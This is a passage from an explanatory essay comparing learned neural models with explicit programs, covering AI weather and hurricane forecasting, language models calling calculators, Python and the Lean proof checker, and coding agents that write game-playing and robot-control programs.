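In February 2025 the European centre put its own learned model, AIFS, into operation alongside the simulation, and it added a learned ensemble that July. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that AIFS's forecasts of hurricane strength were worse than historical averages. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes the centre's remedy, which cut the error by a factor of three in tests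 on 2025 storms. So far it applies only to the single forecast, not the ensemble.

Forecasting a hurricane used to require two kinds of simulation. Global models are best at predicting a storm's path, because large-scale winds steer it, but predicting its strength requires a much finer grid to simulate processes near the core. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, trained on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and expert records of almost 5,000 storms, predicts both path and strength. The company's *WeatherNext* (2026), a post accompanying the model's publication in Nature that August, reports that in tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. An improvement of that size had previously taken about a decade.

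The model uses data with a resolution of only 28 kilometres, and a smaller version performs well at 111 kilometres. Researchers had thought that good forecasts of a storm's strength required a very fine grid, and they don't yet know why this model can make them without one.

The US National Hurricane Center began using DeepMind's model in its official forecasts in 2025, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). Up to 6 September 2026, the model on its own was more accurate than the center at forecasting where storms would go in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, by as much as 30% at five days. The two were about equally accurate on storm strength, and both were less accurate than a method that combines several models and corrects their biases.

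The official forecast is hard to beat because the forecasters see the output of many models, including DeepMind's. But Lowry explains that they give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts steady, since officials can't plan an evacuation around a prediction that jumps every six hours. DeepMind's track forecast for Hurricane Lowell had much smaller errors than the official one, but it shifted erratically at first.

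Comparisons between learned models and physics simulations are more relevant to the dispute over equations. When Hurricane Isaias approached the US Gulf Coast in October 2026, the European and American physics ensembles put its landfall too far west and at least a day late. DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead, and its predicted location was the closest to the actual one, Destin, Florida. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, adds that the European and American learned ensembles also predicted the track far better than their physics-based counterparts.

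Chalumeau and colleagues found a pattern similar to that of Isaias across the 2025 season. They took archived ensemble forecasts that started shortly before each storm began, turned the predicted positions into a probability map, and measured the probability each map assigned to the storm's actual position. DeepMind's FGN model did better than the European physics ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms with comparable forecasts, and typically assigned about two and a half times as much probability to the actual position. GenCast did better than the physics ensemble for 78%. When all three were compared, the physics ensemble did best for 7%.

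In the same study, both general-purpose networks underestimated the strongest winds, while the simulation's average error stayed below 10%. DeepMind's specialised hurricane model probably avoids much of this problem because it also trained on direct records of storm strength.

### Storms unlike any in the training data

A simulation applies the same equations to a breeze and a record-breaking storm, while a network relies only on its training data. To test how much this matters, Sun and colleagues trained 25 copies of FourCastNet, five on each of five datasets, and tested them on 20 storms that reached Category 5, the strongest class of hurricane.

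| What the team removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Storms reach nearly the right strength |
| A random quarter of the data, but no strong storms | About the same |
| Storms of Category 3 and above, everywhere | Storms stop strengthening at about Category 3 |
| Storms of Category 3 and above, in the western Pacific or the North Atlantic only | Storms in that ocean still strengthen, many of them to Category 5 |

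The random removal rules out a simple shortage of data as the explanation. When a storm was already stronger than any in their training data, the third group of networks predicted that it would weaken. Tests on ordinary weather, or even on the paths of strong storms, would not have revealed this failure, because these networks forecast both about as well as the others did. Their training data included winter storms with equally low pressures, but those storms get their energy in a different way, and training on them didn't help.

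Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found the same weakness without removing anything. They collected every case in 2020 when a location broke its record for that month, including 162,751 heat records. GraphCast and another learned model, FuXi, beat the European simulation on temperature overall, but the simulation beat all the learned models on the records at nearly every lead time. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their predictions had a soft limit.

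Selecting cases by what happened can favour a model that predicts too many extremes. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast was for record-breaking weather, and the simulation still did better. They tested only models that make a single forecast, but they expect ensemble models to have the same problem because those train on the same historical data. Learned models can also do poorly on weather that behaves unusually, even if it isn't unusually strong. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, a Chinese network, predicted typhoon tracks better than simulations overall, but not for the few typhoons that turned sharply.

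Learned models can sometimes predict an event that is unprecedented where it happens. In April 2024 the Dubai area received 60 millimetres of rain in twelve hours, almost double the area's maximum of 33 millimetres in the training data. GraphCast and AIFS both predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) attributes these forecasts to similar storms elsewhere in the northern hemisphere that had brought as much rain or more, and reports no evidence that the networks extrapolated from weaker storms. The European simulation also forecast the rain accurately.

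This fits the theory of learning from examples, whose guarantees cover only new cases that resemble the training examples. A good forecast of a very strong hurricane doesn't prove that a network can forecast events unlike those in its training data, because the historical record contains other very strong hurricanes.

### Accurate forecasts with inconsistent physics

High above the surface, the winds around a hurricane roughly obey a balance between the inward push of the pressure and the outward effects of the air's circular motion and the Earth's rotation:

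g · s = V²/r + f · V

Here s is how steeply a surface of equal pressure rises away from the centre, g is the acceleration due to gravity, V is the wind speed, r is the distance from the centre, and f depends on latitude. If the wind is 50 metres per second at a distance of 50 kilometres from the centre of a storm at 20 degrees north, the surface has to rise about 5.4 metres per kilometre.

ERA5 satisfies this balance because a physical simulation produced it. In Sun and colleagues' 2025 experiment, FourCastNet's forecasts broke the balance within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre, whether or not the networks had trained on strong storms. Those that had therefore predicted the storms' strength fairly well without getting the physics right. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) discusses how accurate learned models can also depart from the physics by missing the butterfly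 effect, in which tiny disturbances grow until they change the weather everywhere.

The newer models look better on a less demanding test. Chalumeau and colleagues compared each storm's strongest wind with its lowest pressure. Stronger winds should accompany lower pressure, and the rank correlation between the two was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the European centre's estimates of the weather. FGN learned this relationship even though its training scored each quantity at each place separately. But a model can reproduce an overall relationship without satisfying the exact balance at every point.

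### Keeping some of the equations

Hybrid models combine known physics with learned components. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) introduced NeuralGCM, which solves the equations for large-scale flow on a grid, as an ordinary simulation does. A neural network replaces the handwritten formulas for clouds and other small-scale processes. At each step, the program adds the network's corrections to the changes it calculates from the equations. The designers wrote the solver so that gradients can pass backwards through it, which lets them train the network on the accuracy of the whole forecast.

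Like Stockfish, these hybrids use explicit code where people know an efficient method and a trained network where they don't. They may still forecast unprecedented storms poorly, because such conditions are absent from the learned part's training data. Sun and colleagues wrote in 2025 that hybrids need testing before anyone assumes they do better on such storms. They were also unsure that constraining a network to satisfy the wind balance would help, since the networks that failed on strong storms kept the balance about as well as those that succeeded.

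They thought it more promising to use physical models to simulate storms stronger than any on record and add them to the training data. A fast network could pick out which simulated storms were likely to become extreme, so that computing time for the slow simulation would go to those. Networks would then depend on simulations even more than they do now.

Dependence on ERA5 already appears to make learned models underestimate the strongest storms. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in tropical cyclones. Chalumeau and colleagues found that the storms predicted by FGN and GenCast were close to ERA5's in strength, even after further training on more accurate data. They suspect that the original training still influences the models, though their comparison can't prove it.

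Simulating a system isn't necessarily the best way to predict it, even when its rules are known, which is also a reason for caution about simulating brains. The equations of the atmosphere are short, but a program that applies them has to use a coarse grid and rough formulas for everything smaller. A network can learn better approximations from records of past weather. This is evidence that learning is efficient, but it doesn't show that learning is necessary, because simulations produced useful forecasts decades before the networks existed. The networks also depended on simulations to fill the gaps between scattered observations and give them a complete record to learn from.

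## Language models that call exact tools, 2022 to 2026

In weather forecasting, trained networks took over work that explicit programs used to do, but language models often hand work to such programs. When part of a task has exact rules, a model can make a tool call, which sends that part to a calculator, a database or a Python interpreter, and then use the result. Both sides of the dispute can cite this practice, because the most general AI systems are learned models but rely on programs that nobody trained.

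### One multiplication, step by step

Suppose someone asks a language model to multiply 483,920,175,662 by 719,304,886,251. There are about 8 × 10²³ pairs of 12-digit numbers, so the model has almost certainly never seen the answer. It could work through the school method in writing, but that takes 144 products of single digits and a lot of carrying, and one slip would spoil the result. With a calculator, the work goes like this:

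1. The model recognizes that the question calls for an exact product and that it has a tool for this. Its developers have usually put a short description of each tool into the text it receives.
2. The model writes a call in an agreed format, such as calculator(483920175662 * 719304886251). It has to pick the right operation and copy all 24 digits correctly.
3. The program that runs the model detects the finished call, pauses the model and passes the expression to the calculator.
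4. The calculator follows a fixed procedure and returns 348086146909118848623162.
5. The program adds this number to the model's text. The model carries on from there and gives the answer in whatever form the person asked for.

The calculator doesn't check whether multiplication was the right operation. If the model copied a digit wrongly, it would get the exact product of the wrong numbers. It could catch a large error by checking that the answer is about 3.5 × 10²³ and ends in 2. The model also needs a calculator that keeps every digit. Many programs keep only about 16 significant digits of a large number, so they would lose roughly the last eight digits of this product.

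*What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as a function of a program that runs outside the language model, which the model uses by writing the function's name and inputs. Such tools can also look up the weather or send an email. The survey found few cases where tools had helped much with translation, summarizing or judging the mood of a text. These tasks have no good method without machine learning, so the tool would usually be another neural network, often weaker than the model calling it. Explicit tools therefore help mainly with tasks like multiplication, while the learned model still handles tasks like reading handwriting.

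### Learning when to call

By 2022 several groups had connected language models to calculators, search engines and Python interpreters. Their methods needed either a lot of human labelling or advance knowledge of which tool a task required. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model produce its own training examples instead.

The team, at Meta, started with GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion weights, and a handful of demonstrations for each of five tools. The model went through ordinary web text and proposed places where a call might help. In the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", for example, a useful call divides 400 by 1,400 just before the percentage. A program ran each proposed call, measured the model's loss on the words that followed, and kept the call only if

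L(without the result) − L(with the result) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold chosen for each tool. Seeing 0.29 makes "29%" easier to predict, so a call like this passes. In another sentence, about "85 patients (23%)", the model proposed dividing 85 by 23. The calculator correctly returned 3.70, but the number was useless there and slightly raised the loss.

The team then trained the model further on the text with the surviving calls inserted. The resulting model, Toolformer, got 29% to 44% right on three sets of arithmetic word problems. The original GPT-J got 5% to 10%, and GPT-3, which was about 25 times larger, got 10% to 20%. Toolformer called the calculator on 97.9% of the problems.

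Schick and colleagues also tried the method on four smaller models. Tools made little difference to those with 124 million and 355 million weights, except for a Wikipedia search. Models began to benefit from the other tools only at about 775 million weights. So even using a calculator sensibly took a fairly capable learned model, at least with this training method. The method was also wasteful, since more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

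### What a model would otherwise have to store

In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) explain the benefit of tools in terms of memory. In their example, a model has to judge whether a + b = c is true. The numbers a and b run from 0 to M − 1, and c runs from 0 to 2M − 2, which makes M²(2M − 1) possible equations. For M = 1,000, that is about two billion equations, of which a million are true. From an earlier theorem about memorization, they conclude that the information a learner must retain about its training examples to get close to the lowest possible error grows at least in proportion to M³. With a tool that checks the equation, the learner needs to retain none, because its weights no longer have to depend on the examples.

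The lower bound best fits a learner that treats each equation as a separate fact, because one that finds the rule for addition needs far fewer parameters. For ten-digit numbers, M³ is 10³⁰, yet Papailiopoulos's leaderboard includes a trained network that adds such numbers with 62 parameters. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that networks can't learn arithmetic with few parameters.

Small language models often don't seem to have learned arithmetic compactly. Kang and colleagues found that a Llama model with one billion weights became much less accurate at verifying calculations when they included more three-digit numbers, while a model with three billion weights stayed steady. Letting the smaller model write and run code removed most of the drop. In another test, the small model wrote several solutions to each problem, used code to discard those with faulty arithmetic, and used a learned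 score to pick the best of the rest. This method beat a Llama model with eight billion weights on MATH, a set of competition problems.

Facts are a clearer case than sums because no rule generates them. A person's birthplace, for example, doesn't follow from their name. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model can store at most about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter under ideal training, although some measurements go up to 3.6. Identifying one of 1,000 towns takes about ten bits, so at two bits per parameter, storing a birthplace for each of the world's eight billion people would take the full capacity of about 40 billion parameters.

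Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, proved that a model's parameter count limits the number of facts it can hold in its weights. They also proved that a model of fixed size can recall any number of facts from a database, because it only has to copy the name and the kind of fact into a query, then copy out the result. In a March 2026 talk of the same title, Odonnat, Houliston and colleagues (2026) presented experiments with small transformers trained from scratch. The model size needed for 95% recall rose in proportion to the number of facts when the models had no database, but levelled off when they had one.

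The transformers with a database still memorized facts when there were only a few. With more facts, they switched to a general rule for writing queries, which also worked on databases they had never seen. Some of these networks had only 60,000 to 600,000 weights, so Toolformer's threshold of 775 million isn't a general requirement for using tools. That threshold applied to models that had to pick out useful calls in ordinary text, which is much harder than answering one kind of question.

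Odonnat and colleagues also taught new facts to existing language models. Storing the facts in the weights took many more training steps than teaching the models to use a database, and made the models worse at an unrelated test of common sense. The facts in a database still have to be collected, as they did for Cyc. But here a trained model turns an ordinary question into a query, a step that never worked reliably for Cyc.

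### Token budgets and computing power

Lin and Xu's *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) proves that running Python enlarges the set of solutions a model can reach. Its first proof uses an idealized function that assigns each input a fixed, random string of m bits. A model with the tool can run the function to get the output, but a model without it has to guess, and is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ, which is about one in a million for 20 bits.

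This proof assumes a function that nobody could work out by thinking. Real functions of this kind, such as the SHA-256 hash used in cryptography, are ordinary programs whose steps a model could in principle write out one at a time. Lin and Xu therefore add a more practical argument based on the limited number of tokens (words and parts of words) that a model can handle at once. A Python loop that tests ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens, and one that tests ten billion takes about the same. Writing out each test takes at least one token per number, so for any token limit, a large enough problem will not fit when written out but will still fit as a program.

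By this argument, a language model doesn't need a tool to multiply two 12-digit numbers, since it can write out the 144 single-digit products in a few thousand tokens. Multiplying two 7,000-digit numbers this way would take 49 million such products, far too many to write out.

Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) ask in *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* whether a tool lets a model compute something that no model of its kind could compute alone. They study recurrent models, which read one symbol at a time and keep a fixed number of bits of memory, so a model with B bits can be in at most 2ᴮ states. If the tool also has a fixed number of states and a fixed set of commands, a slightly larger model can replace it by tracking the tool's state in its own memory. A tool that reports whether the input contains an odd number of 1s has two states, so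 replacing it takes about one extra bit. A calculator limited to 12-digit numbers has to hold two inputs and a result, which takes about 160 bits. The calculator may save a lot of work, but by this standard it adds no computing power.

A language model can compute more when it has a tool that gives it unlimited memory. Zubić and colleagues represent this tool as an endless tape on which the model can read a cell, write in it or move to the next one. With the tape, a small fixed model can carry out any computation that any computer can. For example, to check whether two strings of n bits are identical, a model without a tool has to remember the whole first string while it reads the second. That takes at least 2ⁿ states, or about a million for 20 bits. With the tape, one small model can compare strings of any length.

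As with the hand-coded networks for addition, proving that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training would find them.

### Python in practice

Lin and Xu tested their theory on Qwen3-8B, an open Chinese model with eight billion weights. The table shows the share of problems the model solved in one attempt and the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts. AIME is an American competition for school students, and the Omni-MATH problems are 512 of the hardest in a collection of olympiad questions.

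| Test | Text only, 1 attempt | With Python, 1 attempt | Text only, 256 attempts | With Python, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

With 256 attempts per problem, 15.4% of the Omni-MATH problems were solved only by the version with Python, and 1.8% only by the text-only version. The version with Python had also received extra reinforcement learning, so Python may not explain the whole difference. But earlier research had found that such training improves a text-only model's first attempts without extending what it can solve in many attempts, which suggests that Python accounts for much of the gain at 256.

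The model used Python for more than arithmetic. One problem asks about polygons with m sides of length a and n sides of a different length b, and wants to know for how many pairs (m, n), with both numbers up to 100, such a polygon fits inside a circle of radius a + b. The model used geometry to reduce this to a single equation, with x standing for a/(a + b):

m · arcsin(x/2) + n · arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

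The model then wrote a short program that tested all 10,000 pairs for a solution and found 940 that had one. Lin and Xu also had another AI model rate how well each problem suited computation. Even on the problems rated least suitable, access to Python raised the share solved within 256 attempts by about nine percentage points.

When Lin and Xu trained the model to call Python earlier in its work, the average number of calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy stayed the same.

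### Average error and exact answers

György and colleagues argued in 2025 that general intelligence requires exact learning, not only a low average error, and showed how much these two goals can differ. The gains from tools seem to support their argument.

Two rules for comparing whole numbers can be almost indistinguishable from random examples. One returns yes if the left number is greater than the right, and the other also returns yes if they are equal. For random numbers of m bits, the rules disagree on one pair in 2ᵐ. Twelve-digit numbers have about 40 bits, so a learner that picked the wrong rule would make about one mistake in a trillion on random pairs, but it would be wrong every time the two numbers were equal. György and colleagues prove that with fewer than 2³⁹ random examples, about 550 billion, any learner has at least a one-in-four chance of failing to identify one of the two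 rules. Ordinary multilayer networks have a similar problem with this comparison because they start with no preference for one answer over the other.

A teacher can avoid the problem by showing the learner one pair of equal numbers. György and colleagues prove that one kind of simple classifier can learn any suitable rule on d binary inputs from at most 2d + 2 well-chosen examples. Two 40-bit numbers make 80 inputs, so the limit is 162 examples. However, the teacher has to know the rule to choose the examples, and more flexible learners need more of them.

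György and colleagues cite an experiment on a transformer whose initial weights solved a logic problem exactly. Ordinary training on examples of the same problem could destroy the exact solution, because the training objective favoured different weights.

Teaching a model to write out its steps helps a lot. György and colleagues trained a small transformer on logic puzzles, such as deciding whether someone is grumpy given that they are frail and that frail people are grumpy. In earlier work, networks that answered directly did almost perfectly on puzzles from one generator but failed on puzzles from another. The new network wrote down each deduction before answering, and scored 1.0 on the kind of puzzle it had trained on and 0.999 on the other kind. This is impressive but not exact. An argument of 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, would be entirely correct only 37% of the time.

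The argument is weakest where it links exactness to general intelligence. People are the standard example of general intelligence, and they make mistakes in arithmetic and publish faulty proofs. If exactness were essential, people wouldn't qualify either. György and colleagues also make a stronger case for exactness on safety grounds, since a rare mistake may be unacceptable in a system that can do serious damage.

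Their evidence of failure is also dated. It includes GPT-4's 0.6% success rate on a set of travel-planning problems. They concede that newer models often lack the faults researchers report, and that more training of the current kind might eventually remove the mistakes that matter in practice.

György and colleagues argue that exact programs are not enough on their own, because they are useful only if the learned model correctly translates the problem into the program's language. One system they cite translated mathematical problems into formal language correctly 76% of the time for familiar kinds of problem and 46% of the time for unfamiliar ones. Mathematics has since become the best test of how much accurate translation matters.

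### Finding a proof and checking it

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs, with a program that checks them. The checker contains no trained weights. It accepts a theorem only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms or previously accepted theorems. For example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers, 2k and 2l, is even has to supply a whole number whose double is 2k + 2l. Lean can confirm that k + l works. If a model supplied k × l instead, Lean would reject the proof, however convincing the model's explanation.

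A proof checker makes an unreliable prover useful because it rejects every wrong proof. If a model's attempts to prove a theorem succeed only 1% of the time, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof, and the checker can identify it without anyone having to search through the wrong ones. The checker can't supply a proof if the model never finds a correct one.

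In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean throughout its search for proofs. People first translated that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems into Lean by hand. A trained network then proposed steps, and Lean accepted or rejected them. AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. Some of the problems took them up to three days, while contestants get nine hours. György and colleagues point out that the network's mistakes can slow such a system down but can't make it accept a false proof.

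A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the olympiad's gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary mathematical language. According to a post in the *Zulip Chat Archive* of Lean's users, OpenAI's model used no tools, code, internet access or Lean, and had about as much time as the contestants. Its developers hadn't trained it mainly for the olympiad. This is strong evidence that a learned model can reason reliably through a long argument without explicit machinery.

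In 2026 learned models moved on to open research problems. A general-purpose model from OpenAI disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI hadn't trained the model specially for mathematics or given it a system for searching through proof strategies. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. Few people have the expertise to do this kind of checking. OpenAI also ran a model on ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof, and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

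Lean can do much of this work once a proof exists. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, describes how an internal version of the company's Astra model solved ten open problems, using tokens that would have cost about $2,000 at commercial rates. People wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model then translated each into Lean.

InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension on 18 October 2026, and that a Lean version of the proof followed the next day. Christopher Sogge proposed the conjecture in 1991, and mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. It implies that waves can focus very strongly only for a short time. The new result also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture.

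杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that the key step was a new auxiliary differential equation. So a trained network found the central idea, and an explicit program confirmed that the argument worked. OpenAI also published a Lean-checked disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain computing problems are. A third result, about the mathematical foundations of particle physics, went to outside experts for review.

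The mathematical results answer much of György and colleagues' objection. Statistical training made the models good enough to find proofs that an exact checker accepts, although the models themselves are still not exact. The models also translated their own arguments into Lean, the step that had often failed in 2025. This approach depends on having a checker, and Lean can't check whether a model has understood an ambiguous tax form or diagnosed a patient correctly.

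### What Lean leaves to people

Even in mathematics, Lean checks only what someone has written in its language. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* examined OpenAI's August release for ways in which an incomplete proof could pass. The ten main files contained no extra axioms and no uses of "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A person still has to judge whether each formal statement means the same as the conjecture it is supposed to express. If it doesn't, the result is a correct proof of the wrong theorem. For example, Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 when both are natural numbers, so a formula copied carelessly from a textbook can change meaning.

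The formal statement may also cover less than the paper. In early December 2026 OpenAI released six papers about four-dimensional spaces that have the same topology as a sphere but a different smooth structure, which governs how calculus works on them. One such space is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and Lean accepted a proof that one exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the papers also state that there are infinitely many, which the accepted proof doesn't cover.

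A checked proof can also be hard to learn from. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complained that the write-up of one of the August results explained the routine set-up at length and then introduced its key idea, deep in the paper, as if it were obvious. A Lean proof showed that the theorem was true but could not show which steps were interesting, and Yuen wrote that it "doesn't give me any understanding".

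### Are learned models incomplete?

Language models use tools to get around limits that come from finite memory and time, so these limits are weak evidence about whether intelligence has to be learned. The theorems show that weights can hold only so many facts, that a fixed memory can't handle strings of every length, and that some calculations are too long to write out. This gives some support to the view that learned models lack something essential. But people have these limits too and use reference books, paper and calculators, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. A handwritten general intelligence would also need somewhere to store facts and intermediate results.

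For small exact tasks, tools are better seen as a convenience. A capable model could write out a 12-digit multiplication, as a careful person could, but a calculator is faster and more reliable. Models do need outside help to test ten million cases or recall billions of unrelated facts. Even so, the olympiad results show that they can do a lot of exact reasoning without it.

In *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Jun Sun (2026) argues that the purpose of explicit symbols is changing. The argument starts from what Sun calls the Compression Principle, that every computational model simplifies reality and explicit reasoning makes up for what the model leaves out. A traffic light reduces a busy junction to three signals, which suits drivers who can't keep track of every vehicle. Self-driving cars that shared data and predicted each other's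 paths might not need the light, but pedestrians and regulators still would. Sun expects AI systems to need less explicit reasoning as their models of the world become richer. People's memory and attention won't grow in the same way, so Sun expects people to rely more on symbols to specify what a system should do and to check what it did.

OpenAI's use of Lean fits this description well, since the models found the proofs first and the formal versions then gave other people a reason to trust them. Calculators and Python fit it less well. The program that tested 10,000 polygons produced the answer itself, and chess engines still combine a trained evaluation with an explicit search. The Compression Principle also fits mathematics poorly, because a precisely stated conjecture leaves nothing out, yet proving it can take hundreds of pages of reasoning. Sun accepts that machines will keep using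 symbols wherever these help with computation, which seems to include much of mathematics and programming.

### The work that stays with the learned model

The learned model has to turn a problem into a form that a tool can process. In the polygon problem, the hard part was finding the equation, and Python only had to test it. A mistake at this stage is damaging because, by Sun's principle, correct reasoning afterwards cannot restore a relevant distinction that the formal version of the problem leaves out.

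The model also has to choose a suitable method, because Python will run an unsuitable one just as accurately. The polygon program looked for solutions by checking whether the larger side of the equation at one end of an interval became the smaller side at the other end. This test happened to work for this problem, but it can miss solutions when an interval contains two of them, because the same side may be larger at both ends.

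Finally, the model has to judge the tool's output, and easy access to tools may make it less careful. The research lab Megagon describes a 2026 study in which tools raised the accuracy of language models' final answers by up to 19.3 percentage points. But when the researchers compared the reasoning behind the answers, models without tools won up to 41.5% more often. Models with tools tended to treat the output as a shortcut and gave poor justifications for correct answers. Poor justifications hardly matter for a quick sum, but they do matter when someone has to rely on the explanation.

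People also still do part of this work. In a conversation that OpenAI summarized in March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao and OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, agreed that AI helped most where its results were easy to verify, and that frontier research still depended on human judgement and a careful choice of goals. Models have since proved major conjectures, which seems to strengthen the first point and weaken the second. But mathematicians had posed those conjectures long before and had written down exactly what would count as a solution.

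## AI models that write the explicit program themselves, 2023 to 2026

People wrote nearly all the calculators, interpreters and proof checkers that language models call, but models can now write programs of their own. This weakens the strongest practical argument against handwritten programs, which is that Cyc and the expert systems ran short of human labour to write and repair their rules.

*Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) describes how projects built on handwritten rules usually go. Someone adds a rule to fix one case, another case breaks, and after enough patches nobody dares to delete anything. Weng thinks many handwritten rules were good enough but took too much work to maintain. Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files, run programs and read the results, greatly reduce that work.

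### Proposing and testing

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, from December 2023, was an early success. People supplied the outline of a program and a way to score it, and a language model repeatedly rewrote one short function. The system ran and scored each version, then gave the best ones back to the model to build on. One task was to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions in each dimension, with no three on a line. In eight dimensions, where the grid has 6,561 points, FunSearch found a program that chooses 512. The largest set known before had 496. Mathematicians could read the program to see how it built the set.

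AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, edits whole programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. It also wrote a scheduling rule for Google's data centres that recovers about 0.7% of the company's computing power. AlphaEvolve depends on a score that a computer can calculate. Games and simulated robots provide such a score, so researchers used them in 2026 to test how far this approach can go.

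### Programs that play games

Weng asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to play the Atari game Breakout with rules alone. An early version of the program scored 387. It returned the ball reliably, but the ball got stuck in a repeating path that hit no new bricks. Codex found the problem by inspecting a video and a log of the last few dozen moves, then added a rule to aim slightly off-centre after a long spell without points. This raised the score to 507. A correction for fast, low balls raised it to 839, and a change to how the program aimed late in the game raised it to 864, the maximum.

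Codex also wrote a controller for Ant, a simulated four-legged body with eight joints. A rhythmic gait scored 2,291 on average. After Codex added a planner that tests small adjustments in a physics simulator before each step, the score passed 6,000, within the range that trained networks commonly reach. The approach did much worse on Montezuma's Revenge, a game that requires long-term exploration. One program scored 400 points, but mostly by replaying a fixed series of 86 moves.

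A program can also replace the model that wrote it. In *AutoHarness* (2026), Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash model wrote programs that could play 16 text games without calling any language model. The programs averaged 0.870, against 0.844 for GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, playing the games directly. GPT-5.2 did better in five of the games, the programs did better in three, and the other eight were ties. The programs in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) also ran without further model calls and got the highest scores in all three versions of a cooperative game.

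The evidence also suggests that an agent can learn more from a few attempts by revising a program than by training its model's weights. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) tested both methods on unfamiliar visual games. Training the weights on a single game gave only modest gains, while revising a program after a few attempts led to more progress in all five categories of game.

Programs written by human competitors are a tougher comparison. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 12 games and 1,920 archived programs from an annual contest at Tsinghua University. Programs written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 finished first in six games, and none of the seven AI systems tested finished first in the other six. An AI-written program ranked first in five of the six games with the shortest rules, but in only one of the six with the longest. Models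 may be worse at turning complicated rules into a good strategy, though the games also differ in other ways.

Experience helped shape these explicit programs. Codex used scores to revise its Breakout rules, including numbers such as how far off-centre to aim. By a broad definition, this is learning from data. The main difference from training a network is that a model writing rules can diagnose a failure from one video and fix it with one new rule, because it starts with a lot of knowledge about balls and bouncing.

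Sometimes the model has to keep writing programs throughout the task. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents that controlled their players through code. Over 27 hours, the agents wrote 2,783 programs and their players died 605 times before they defeated the game's final dragon. None of the programs can play Minecraft on its own, and the trained models were still deciding what to do next when the game ended.

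### Programs that control robots

In *RHO*, Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write robot controllers as ordinary software, whereas many recent controllers are trained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. An agent edits the controller, tries it in a simulator, reads the error messages and submits a new version. The system accepts the new version if it earns more reward than the version it was edited from on a small batch of tasks. It also keeps versions that are best at a particular task, even if they are worse overall, since a good final program may descend from one of them.

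The hardest test moved objects to new starting positions or changed the instructions. The coding agents' controller succeeded in 45.0% of 3,000 trials. Of two trained networks, π0.5 averaged 12.83% and OpenVLA 0%. The altered tasks were new to both the controller and the networks. The networks had learned from demonstrations of the original tasks, while the agents had improved the controller by trying those tasks in the simulator.

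In a separate test of seven tasks, the written controller succeeded in 70% of trials. It lifted a cube in 98 of 100 attempts but fitted a nut onto a peg in only one of 100. An agent that wrote its controller in a single session, without the repeated selection, reached at most 30%. The full search took 200 rounds and cost $2,821, much less than the labour for Cyc.

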